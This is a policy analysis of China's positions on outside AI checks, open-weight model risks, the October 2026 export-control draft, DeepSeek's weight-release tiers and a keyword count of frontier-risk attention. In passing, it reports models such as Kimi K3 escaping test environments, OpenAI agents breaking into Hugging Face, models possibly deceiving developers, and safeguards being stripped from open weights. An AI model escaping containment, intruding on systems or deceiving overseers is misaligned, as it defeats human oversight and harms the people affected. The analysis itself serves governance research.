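An outside check is any arrangement that lets someone other than the developer and its own government find out what a system can do, or intervene when it fails. China's official position differs from one check to the next:

| Check | Official position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Proposed in general terms; accepted in principle with the United States | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025 Action Plan |
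| Mutual recognition of safety tests | Proposed | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025 Action Plan |
| Shared emergency response | Proposed | Jiemian, English text of the 2026 Chair's Statement |
| Foreign inspection | Not addressed | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023 Initiative |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Not addressed | CNA, on the lack of a Chinese proposal |
| Limits on compute | Opposed if one country imposes them; shared limits not addressed | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023 Initiative |

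Experts have filled in some of the detail that officials leave out, most fully in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Zeng Yi led the work with a Cambridge researcher, and people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and CAICT contributed. The report is not a government position, but its proposals show what Chinese institutions can discuss in public.

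**Incident reporting.** China's texts don't specify what a country must report. Zeng and colleagues suggest a cross-border reporting system for high-risk models. They point to the convention on nuclear accidents, which obliges states to notify others promptly if radiation may cross a border, and to the international scale for rating nuclear events. With a similar scale for AI, US and Chinese officials could agree in advance that any event above a certain level required a call through their incident channel.

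**Mutual recognition of safety tests** appears in the 2025 Action Plan as a form of development aid. In the 2026 Chair's Statement, the host instead called for mutual recognition of standards, partly to lower the cost of cooperation. The usefulness of either would depend on what the tests measure. China's compulsory review of chatbots mainly covers content, so an American regulator who accepted the results would learn little about whether a model resists shutdown.

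**Shared emergency response** has the strongest official support of the six, because the 2026 Chair's Statement calls for it "on a global scale". Zeng and colleagues say it could include suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of a model and freezing financial flows. These measures are intrusive if the experiment is in another country. The experts cite the World Health Organization's emergency committee as a precedent, but that committee only gives advice, and governments decide whether to follow it.

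The closest official text on **foreign inspection** is the 2023 Initiative, which supports discussing an international institution "to govern AI" within the UN. The ministry did not say whether the institution should have inspectors. Zeng and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) verification system as relevant experience. They also mention a milder model, the nuclear safety convention, under which governments report on their own power stations and answer questions from other governments. Such peer review would fit China's stated principles most easily because foreigners would not need to enter laboratories, but it would catch fewer violations because each government would choose what to report.

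In September 2026, Anthropic proposed placing **outside evaluators inside companies**. CNA reports that China has not proposed this. China Daily objected mainly to who was making the rules. It compared the American companies' plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules "before the guest list is announced", and added that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global". Having Chinese evaluators inside Chinese companies would avoid that objection.

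Foreign researchers can already test some Chinese models after release because the developers publish the parameters. Researchers who tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 this way found that it could get around a test environment. An evaluator inside the company could have looked for the problem earlier.

**Limits on compute** (the computing power used for training) divide the scientists from the officials most clearly. The 2024 Beijing statement proposes that governments register large training runs. China's official texts condemn "unilateral coercive measures" in the AI supply chain and call for more computing power, especially in poorer countries. Zeng and colleagues propose "coordinated management" of computing power and chips, but partly to secure fair access, and they cite the World Trade Organization's experience with monopolies. Beijing would almost certainly reject a freeze on each country's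 total compute, because it would leave the United States with several times as much as China. A limit on each training run would treat both countries alike.

### Rules written by rivals, and rules without checks

China's case against oversight by its rivals has some merit. Countries at the frontier know the technology best, so they tend to write the standards. Companies that come later must then pay to meet rules designed around their competitors' products. Zeng and colleagues list this burden among the problems to solve. If market access depends on compliance, as the IDAIS scientists propose, a biased standard can keep a competitor out. Inspectors from a rival country might also learn trade secrets. Amodei's proposal made these fears easy to believe because it combined outside evaluation with tighter chip controls and a lasting lead for democracies.

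The objection applies equally to China's own organisation, WAICO. DW reports that its founding members include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 22 Asian and African countries. No American government would let such a body inspect OpenAI. The objection is therefore a good reason to prevent either rival from controlling oversight, but not a reason to do without it.

A red line that China accepts without outside checks gives other governments little assurance. If China and another country both forbade AI systems to improve themselves without human approval, neither could see from outside whether the other's developers obeyed. A country that secretly ignored the rule might gain a large lead, so each government would have reason to suspect the other and prepare to break the rule too. Developers may not even know they have crossed a red line if their model has learned to deceive them.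 That is why the scientists in Venice asked for both rules and research on verification.

China has accepted prohibitions without checks before. Its nuclear understanding with the United States has no inspectors. CeSIA and The Future Society point out that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a 2021 recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. That recommendation has no inspectors either. These cases suggest that China finds it easier to accept a principle than a means of enforcing it. They don't show that it would refuse enforcement on equal terms, since there is no public sign that the United States has offered such terms.

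The United States has been at least as reluctant. In July 2025 Trump published a strategy for American dominance in AI that promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation", according to AFP's *China says balance between AI development, security 'urgently requires consensus'* (2025). In Shenzhen he vowed to oppose "globalist" regulation, a term that would surely cover foreign inspections of American laboratories. His government restricts China's access to advanced chips but has not offered to limit American companies' computing power in return. As long as Washington rejects global rules, Chinese officials can call for them without having to decide how much access they would give inspectors.

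## How does China's promotion of open-source AI fit with its warnings about misuse and loss of control?

China's promotion of open-source AI is only loosely connected to its warnings about misuse and loss of control. Chinese texts promote open source mainly as a matter of fairness and warn about dangerous AI in separate passages, and none specifies when a model would be too dangerous to publish. In late 2026 the commerce ministry and several developers began to set their own limits, but the ministry's draft rules seem intended at least as much to protect Chinese technology as to prevent harm.

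"Open source" in these texts now usually means open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* counts a model as open if people can freely download, use and modify its weights. Few developers also share their training data and code.

### What changes when a company publishes the weights

If a company offers a model only through its own website, every request passes through its servers. The company can refuse a request, ban a user, fix a fault for all users or switch the model off. It can't do any of this with copies that other people run on their own machines.

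The safeguards inside the model are a weak substitute. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and the American non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could modify every one to get round its protections. A determined user with some technical skill can therefore get round a built-in refusal to discuss pathogens, though it may stop a casual user.

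Flaws in open models are also hard to fix. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that developers can't patch copies they have already released. They can publish a corrected version, but criminals have no reason to install it, and other developers may already have built on the faulty one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series.

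Open weights also make it easier for a model to copy itself outside human control. A closed model would first have to get its weights off the developer's servers, whereas an open model's weights are already on a public website, and nobody could shut down every copy. An escaped system would still need somewhere to run, though, and Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity.

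Openness has safety benefits too. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, credits open models with more transparency and wider testing by outsiders. Open models can also help defenders investigate cyberattacks. The Straits Times reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Investigators have to study attack code closely, and safeguards that block such work can't easily distinguish investigators from attackers.

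### From "open-source terms" to "a responsible manner"

The 2023 Initiative already contains this tension. Its fourth proposal encourages countries to make AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms", and its fifth calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. If control includes being able to stop a system, developers can't guarantee it once a model's weights are public. The Initiative doesn't address this problem, perhaps because few people in 2023 thought an open model could do serious harm.

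Premier Li Qiang spoke about governance and open-source development together when he opened the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. The 2025 Action Plan, published the same day, came closer to connecting the two. Point 5 proposes cross-border open-source communities and "secure, reliable open-source platforms". It also proposes to "clarify and implement the technical safety guidelines for open-source communities", in the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

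The plan doesn't describe the content of these guidelines, which could have covered tests before release or rules for websites that host models. It also addresses them to communities, which receive a model after its developer has decided to publish it. Point 5 ends with a limit that may matter more. It supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources". A model that could help build a weapon might well count as sensitive, but the plan doesn't define the term.

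A year later, Xi put open source in the first of his four proposals in Shanghai and human control in the second. Webster traces Xi's phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 national AI plan, which predates today's large language models, so the phrase covers more than releasing model weights. Webster reads the speech as evidence that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. Ke Jixin, the vice minister for industry, didn't mention this difficulty that day. He promised that China would provide "open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

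The 2026 Chair's Statement is more guarded than Ke. Point 3 calls open source a vital path to inclusive AI, but in Jiemian's English version it says countries should encourage open-source ecosystems "in a responsible manner". This condition replaces the 2025 safety guidelines with a broader requirement that gives developers even less to follow.

Point 3 also calls for governments to respect companies' "independent choices" (尊重企业自主选择, in Xinhua's Chinese text). This protects companies that want to keep their best models closed as well as those that want to publish them. Alibaba had already kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, offering it only through its online service. Webster thinks it did so for commercial reasons, since it runs a large cloud business. Alibaba later published weights for the top Qwen 3.8 models.

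Point 8 of the statement, on frontier models, doesn't mention open source. It calls for leading companies to put guardrails on their models, but anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its guardrails. For such a model, "safe deployment" would have to include the decision whether to publish the weights.

| Text | Support for open source | Safety condition or warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | Technologies available "under open-source terms" | None attached to the clause |
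| 2025 Action Plan | Communities, platforms and shared documentation | Safety guidelines; "non-sensitive" resources |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Not its purpose | Defects spread; criminals train "malicious models" |
| Xi's speech, 2026 | First of four proposals | In a separate proposal |
| 2026 Chair's Statement | "Vital" path to inclusive AI | "In a responsible manner" |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Not its purpose | Users can remove safeguards; no universal repair |

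### What the domestic framework adds

The domestic texts discuss the danger more openly. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. In it, TC260 warned that defects in an open model could spread and grow as others built on it, and that open foundation models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The only specific countermeasure it proposed was to assess more carefully how security flaws spread. That might help companies that build on Qwen in good faith, but it wouldn't hinder a criminal. Sheehan and Singer find the remedy unsatisfying, though they consider the acknowledgement of the risks significant.

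In Framework 3.0, TC260 discusses both open and closed models under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms. A closed model's developer designs the safeguards alone, outsiders can't easily audit them, and users can't adjust them. The safeguards may also respond badly to a situation, and Hugging Face's difficulty with American models seems to be an example of this. With an open model, people may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can update every copy.

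The committee doesn't rank these faults or recommend one kind of model over the other, but the faults of open models matter more for catastrophic risk. A dangerous ability in an open model stays available to anyone who has kept a copy, whereas if a closed model refuses a legitimate request, the user can try another model, as Hugging Face did. However, the opacity of closed models could hide a serious danger until it is too late.

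### How far behind, and how well tested?

The danger of publishing a model depends on what it can do. In August 2026 Webster put the leading open Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones, which he described as the consensus in Silicon Valley. That estimate is informal, and the gap can vary widely between skills. He cites an analysis by the American and British governments that found the best Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities. The same analysis found that the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 didn't prevent the model from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

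The largest Chinese training runs used about 2×10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). That is about a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's frontier AI law. But more efficient training can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation, so a model trained with a fifth of the computation isn't necessarily a fifth as dangerous.

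A six-month lag still gives defenders useful time. If an American company finds that its new model can break into banking software and keeps the model private, banks have perhaps half a year to repair their systems before an open model can do the same, and some will finish in time. A biological danger would be harder to address in that period, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

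There is already some evidence of misuse. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*), though the hackers might have managed with another model. Some Chinese models, like some American ones, have also escaped researchers' test environments.

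Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* judged an earlier model, V3.2, unlikely to be dangerous but argued that the company should have tested it anyway. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publication can't take the model back. The research company SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6 percent (about 31) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026). Developers may have tested others privately, and a minor variant doesn't always need a full report, but outsiders can't tell which models went untested.

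### The export rules of October 2026

Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models while Xi and Ke were promoting open source. From June, the commerce ministry led closed-door talks on both open and closed models that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). An unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars set out controls ranging from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

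On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls. Of the 40 technologies they cover, 23 relate to AI, Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
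- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October and that only four, including Kimi K3, had reached the second. Models that are already public would be exempt, which is sensible because a licence can't undo thousands of downloads. But the exemption gives companies a reason to publish powerful models before the rules become final.

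Until then, exporters have to register. ChinaTalk thinks a question on the form about exports without a contract may be aimed at open releases. The system evidently still allowed them. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

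The draft would forbid the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, which is clearly a safety rule. But ChinaTalk classes the licensing of frontier models among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property. A model could need a licence because it ranks in the top ten for training efficiency or number of users, neither of which measures danger, or even because it ranks in the top ten for safety.

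In July, Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina that it was unclear whether the talks reflected worry about alignment or about leaking know-how. The draft's criteria point mostly to know-how. Its exemption for access through websites and apps fits both motives, because online access keeps the technology secret and lets the developer watch for misuse. Refusing a licence would still keep a dangerous model's weights out of foreign hands, whatever the official's reason.

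### What the companies are holding back

Several developers changed their releases that autumn. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before publishing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.AI had reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the model in August. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological abilities, to become capable of real harm.

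Leaving attack material out of the training data suits open models better than teaching them to refuse, because users can remove the refusals and recover what the model learned. If the model never learned a technique, there is less to recover, though a user may be able to train the missing knowledge back in. TC260 recommends the same approach for weapons data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, calls the approach a good balance between cost and effectiveness but says no method eliminates the risk.

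DeepSeek went furthest in December with a policy for deciding when to publish weights. The company assesses four dangers separately: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, to which the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia adds some details:

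| Ability in one area of danger | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the best open model | The usual tests |
| At least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | More analysis and safeguards, approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly a staged release |
| At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

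Suppose a new model is mediocre at biology but as good at hacking as the best closed model. Its hacking result would rule out publication unless DeepSeek could document the margin, even though its biology result would allow it. The company could delay the model, weaken its hacking ability or offer it only online. DeepSeek also has to test the model without the filters that its online service adds, because a hacker would run it without them.

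Most of these thresholds depend on what competing models can do. If a rival published a model that was better at hacking, DeepSeek's could drop to the lowest tier without becoming any safer. A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a model achieves little when criminals can download a better one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next easier to justify. The red lines are supposed to prevent this at the top tier, and DeepSeek bases them mainly on expert judgement and international discussion. The company documents the safety margin internally, so outsiders have to trust its assessment.

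Actualno attributes DeepSeek's policy to a change in Chinese attitudes to risk, including the warnings in Framework 3.0. That is plausible, since the policy covers loss of control, which the export draft doesn't require. But DeepSeek had other possible motives, since it also had to prepare for licensing and hackers had just given it bad publicity.

### Fairness, strategy or danger?

Beijing's case for openness abroad is mainly about fairness. Zheng (2026) reports in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* that China promoted "open source" together with "inclusive AI" at the Shanghai conference. A hospital in a poor country can run a downloaded model without paying an American company or sending it patients' data, and no foreign government can cut off a copy the hospital already has. This is a strong argument for open models in general, but a much weaker one for the few models with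 the most dangerous abilities, since a hospital doesn't need a model that can attack a power grid.

Openness also has commercial benefits. Luong describes a loop in which wide use of Chinese models brings improvements, which attract more users. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. Webster adds that Chinese start-ups lack the chips to serve many users themselves, and publishing the weights lets others supply the computing power. These motives explain why Beijing would be slow to give up open releases over a danger that hasn't yet harmed China, though they don't make the fairness argument insincere.

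They could also lead it to restrict releases. A country whose models others depend on can threaten to withhold the next one. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke concludes from the October draft that Beijing is making clear it can stop the releases.

American critics see danger in both the openness of Chinese models and dependence on them. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns that these models could spread security weaknesses and give the Communist Party influence abroad (CNAS 2026). These are mostly concerns about China's power, and they would remain even if every model were controllable. But CNAS also argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. That is the right test for catastrophic misuse, because a model can be good enough for a terrorist's purposes even if better ones exist.

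Chinese officials may be relying on their country's AI models lagging behind American ones. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced AI produces unexpected dangers, including loss of control, the Americans will probably encounter them first. Beijing could then block similar open releases or allow them with specific safeguards. For this to work, American companies have to notice the danger and disclose it, and Chinese officials have to act before a comparable model is public. The closer Chinese developers come to the frontier, the less time officials have. If a Chinese open model were the first to have a dangerous ability, people would already have downloaded it before officials had any warning.

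## How much attention do the texts give to frontier risk, and has it grown?

Frontier risk takes up a small part of every Chinese text, but a larger part of the 2026 Chair's Statement than of the 2025 Action Plan. Four of the statement's fifteen points (27%) are mainly about safety, compared with one of the plan's thirteen (8%). It is less clear that attention has grown since 2023, because the 2023 Initiative also reaches 27% under a slightly looser counting rule.

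### The texts and the rules

The count covers five Chinese texts: the 2023 Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration of 2024, the 2025 Action Plan, Xi's speech of July 2026 and the 2026 Chair's Statement. The point of comparison is the Bletchley Declaration, the strongest summit text on frontier risk that China has endorsed. Each text has roughly 900 to 1,600 words in English, so a reader can repeat the count in an afternoon.

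The figures come from the official English versions, because Bletchley has no Chinese original. English also has some standing in the series because China sent the Action Plan to the UN Secretary-General in July 2025 with a letter whose Spanish copy, the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025), lists English as the original language. The Chinese versions are useful for checking the translations.

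For the terms, every occurrence in a heading or in the body counts at first, whatever it means. "Development" doesn't include "develop" or "developing". For the points, there are two rules:

- **First request.** A point is about safety if its heading, or the first thing it asks for, concerns protection against harm from AI systems or from people who misuse them.
- **Bulk.** A point is about safety if more of its text concerns such protection than any other subject.

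Privacy, bias, ethics and jobs are separate subjects under both rules.

### How often each term occurs

| Term | 2023 Initiative | Shanghai Declaration | 2025 Action Plan | Xi's speech, 2026 | 2026 Chair's Statement | Bletchley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Controllable, controllability | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
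| Catastrophic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frontier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Red line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Development | 15 | 14 | 24 | 17 | 19 | 5 |
| Capacity | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Sovereignty | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Open source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The word "development" occurs roughly once every 60 to 80 words in each of the five Chinese texts, so the 2026 texts didn't make room for safety by saying much less about development. The Action Plan uses the word most often, largely because it is the longest text. A commentary in China Daily (2025) placed "aligning AI with development goals" at the centre of the plan's six principles. The Bletchley Declaration instead uses "frontier" more than "development", eight times to five.

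The texts rarely use terms for severe risk. Excluding false hits, "human control", "loss of control", "catastrophic" and "frontier" together occur once in the Initiative, never in the Shanghai Declaration or the Action Plan, twice in Xi's speech and three times in the Chair's Statement. The count has risen, but a single added sentence could account for most of the increase.

### False hits and missed ones

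The Action Plan uses the word "frontier" once, in its first sentence, where China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls AI "a new frontier in human development". This is praise for AI as a whole. Xinhua's Chinese text has 新领域 ("new field"), and almost the same phrase opens the Initiative, where the official translation is "new area". The count of "frontier" in the English texts therefore rises from zero in 2023 to one in 2025 only because a translator chose a different word.

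A search of the Chinese text doesn't reveal the mistake, because 前沿 ("frontier") also occurs once in the plan, in point 1, on innovation. The English and Chinese counts match, but they come from different sentences, and neither sentence is about risk. When Xi spoke of "this frontier technology" in 2026, he again meant AI in general. In the Chinese texts, 前沿 is used about dangerous models only twice, both times in point 8 of the Chair's Statement.

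The count of "controllable" is an even less reliable measure of attention to frontier risk. In Jiemian's English version of the Chair's Statement, the word appears once, in point 4, as part of a requirement that data be "manageable, controllable and traceable". The count fell from two to one between 2025 and 2026, even though the drafters restored the demand for human control of AI itself.

The counts for development terms also include false hits. Three of the Action Plan's 24 uses of "development" are in its safety point, in phrases such as "secure development standards". In point 9 of the Chair's Statement, "capacity" refers to the built-in security of AI agents, not to helping poorer countries.

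A keyword search can also miss relevant passages. The Bletchley Declaration discusses loss of control more fully than Xi's speech does, but it ranks below the speech in a search for "loss of control" because it never uses that phrase. The UK Government's text of the declaration uses "issues of control" twice instead.

The choice of Chinese search terms also matters. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) used terms such as 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence"), 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment") to search for Chinese statements. These terms worked for finding scientists and policy advisers who discuss extreme risks, but none of the three occurs in the Chinese versions of the Initiative, the Action Plan, Xi's speech or the Chair's Statement. A search limited to the experts' vocabulary would therefore miss what the leadership has written on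 the subject.

### Coding one proposal

The third proposal of the Initiative is hard to classify, and the long-term trend depends partly on how it is counted. It is three sentences and 83 words long in the official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The proposal uses the word "development" three times: in "AI development", in a list of humanity's common values, and in "research, development, and application". It contains none of the search terms for severe risk. Judged by word counts alone, it would be a proposal about development.

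The proposal's first request is to develop AI for good, respect international law and follow humanity's common values. This is a statement of values, so the proposal doesn't count as a safety proposal under the first-request rule.

The remaining two sentences are a 26-word call for countries to fight the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and a 25-word call for them to be prudent with military AI. Together they make up 51 of the 83 words, so the proposal now counts as safety under the bulk rule.

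Another careful coder might reasonably classify military restraint as arms control instead of safety. Safety would then have 26 words against 32 for values, and the proposal would drop out again. The coding also does not establish how severe the danger is.

The tenth proposal is easier to argue about because it is a single sentence. Its first request is for technology to help govern AI. That technology isn't itself a safety measure, but it is partly meant to prevent AI risks, so a generous coder would include the proposal under the bulk rule.

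### From one point in thirteen to four in fifteen

| Text | First-request rule | Bulk rule | Share of words in safety points (first-request rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | 1 of 11 (9%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 9% |
| Shanghai Declaration | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 31% |
| 2025 Action Plan | 1 of 13 (8%) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 11% |
| Xi's speech, 2026 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 25% |
| 2026 Chair's Statement | 4 of 15 (27%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 22% |

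The last column leaves out introductions and closing passages. Its figures are based on a hand count, so they may be off by a percentage point.

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of points about safety in the conference texts more than tripled, but the share of words only doubled. The share of words is the better measure because it doesn't depend on how drafters divide a text into points. The 2025 plan has one safety point of about 160 words, the longest of its thirteen, while the four safety points in the 2026 Chair's Statement total about 210 words. If the drafters had combined those four into one, safety would have made up one point in twelve, or 8%, the same as in 2025.

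The part on safety makes up 31% of the Shanghai Declaration's length, the largest share in the table, but most of it is about matters other than frontier risk, such as personal data. Safety's share is smaller when measured by parts (one of five, or 20%) or by paragraphs (five of 19, or 26%, if every paragraph under the safety heading counts).

The share of points about safety is a crude measure for Xi's speech, which has only four points. If one more of them had been about safety, the share would have risen from 25% to 50%. The share also leaves out the speech's most important sentence on safety, the one about loss of control, because it comes after the four points, near the end.

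The rise from 2025 to 2026 is fairly robust, since it appears under both rules and in the share of words. The rise since 2023 is less robust because it depends on the rule. Under the first-request rule, the share stays at 8% or 9% in the Initiative and the Action Plan, then jumps in the Chair's Statement. Under the bulk rule, it starts at 27%, falls to 8% in the Action Plan and returns to 27% in the Chair's Statement, which would make the Action Plan an exception.

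Frontier risk takes up the same share of the Chair's Statement and the Initiative, but only the Chair's Statement has points on frontier models and on AI agents. The coverage has become more specific since 2023, even if it hasn't grown as a share of the text.

### What published studies count

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other AI documents on how well they cover 24 kinds of risk. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a document has good coverage of a risk only if it refers to the risk clearly and specifically and describes it in several sentences. This test is much stricter than a word search. The human-control clause in China's Initiative and Xi's half-sentence on loss of control would both fail it. Point 8 of the Chair's Statement, which has two sentences on frontier models, comes closest to passing.

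Those documents come from AGORA, an archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. AGORA's summary of the 2023 Initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omits its clause on human control. The archive marks the summary as awaiting review, so an editor may still add the clause, but anyone who coded the Initiative from the current summary would score it zero on human control.

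*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps how terms connect in American, European and Chinese policy texts. In the Chinese network, the most influential terms, meaning those with the strongest links to other well-connected terms, concern synthetic media and content. The word *anquan* links technical administration and political control. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counts 54 mentions of state-guided development in Chinese texts and 29 of mandatory compliance. Like the term table, both studies indicate that development and public order matter most, but they offer little evidence on whether frontier risk has become more important.

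More talk about safety doesn't necessarily mean stricter rules. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a larger study, used a trained classifier to detect whether one Chinese policy directive broadens or narrows another. Among AI-related directives from 1980 to 2024, it found 1,147 expansions and 86 restrictions in the Xi era, with wide differences between provinces. It found no steady tightening, even though the Initiative and Framework 1.0 both came out during the period it covers. However, that period ends before the Action Plan, and the study doesn't single out frontier risk.

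The choice of documents can affect the results as much as the coding does. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) limits its government sources to official national-level documents, apart from two proposals for an AI law. That rule might exclude the Shanghai Declaration, which the city released, according to China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024). Without the Declaration, the series has no documents between October 2023 and July 2025. A broader sample would include other warnings, such as one about AI and dual-use chemicals that Concordia AI found in China's white paper on arms control.

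MIRI collected the strongest statements it could find, among them Xi's line on loss of control. This is a good way to establish that a leader said something, but the collection doesn't show that Xi said "development" 17 times in the same speech. Yao (2026), the secretary-general of a governance centre at Fudan University, sorts the statement's fifteen points into four dimensions in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*. One dimension is the balance between development and security, but safety doesn't have a heading of its own.

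### What could explain the rise in 2026?

Xiaomeng Lu argues in DigiChina that officials paid more attention to safety as Chinese models approached the frontier. This explanation fits the content of the new points best, since a government worries about guardrails and agents when it has models capable enough to raise those concerns. But capabilities rise every year, so they alone don't explain the drop between 2023 and 2025 under the bulk rule.

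Chinese leaders had access to a warning about loss of control a year before the wording changed, so officials learning about the danger in 2026 can't alone explain the change either. Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned of loss of control through recursive self-improvement around the time of that year's conference in Shanghai. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in private meetings there. The Action Plan that came out of the same conference reflects neither Zheng's warning nor those discussions.

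The incidents of summer 2026 are a weak explanation for the July texts. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month as the conference, when the drafters had presumably done most of their work, and Xi had raised loss of control as early as January. The incidents explain much more about Framework 3.0, which describes similar cases. The dispute over cybersecurity before the conference is a more likely explanation for point 8.

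**A change of author or genre** could explain much of the rise. The main product of the 2025 conference was a plan for cooperation, with a point for each area of work. In 2026 it was a chair's statement, issued the day Xi gave the keynote, and its drafters may have brought back the human-control clause by copying his speech. Premier Li Qiang had also called for human control at the 2025 conference, so the leaders' speeches probably changed less than the conference texts did.

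Genre doesn't explain everything, though. Points 8 and 9 have no counterpart in Xi's speech, so the drafters didn't simply copy them from him. Lu also notes that Xi had given AI safety more attention a few days earlier at a national conference on science and technology. Because that was a different kind of event with a mainly domestic audience, it suggests that the change went beyond one diplomatic text.

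**Talks with Washington** may have contributed too. DW reports that the conference took place while China and the United States were preparing their first government-level AI talks under Trump. Since China was about to discuss frontier models with the Americans, it had reason to show that it took those models seriously. But the talks don't explain Xi's remarks in January, because the two governments agreed to hold the talks only in May.

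The count can't separate these explanations, because all four factors changed between July 2025 and July 2026 and there is only one conference text for each year. Timing and content are better evidence than the percentages. They point more to more capable models and Xi's personal involvement than to the incidents, and the talks may also help explain point 8.

Counting mentions of risk also doesn't measure whether anyone acts on them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to the conference, says that Chinese regulators were still focused mainly on information security and content, and that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain traction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

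A low count is just as poor a guide to intentions. The Action Plan's count for human control is zero, but the Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) shows that Beijing had not withdrawn its demand for human control that year.
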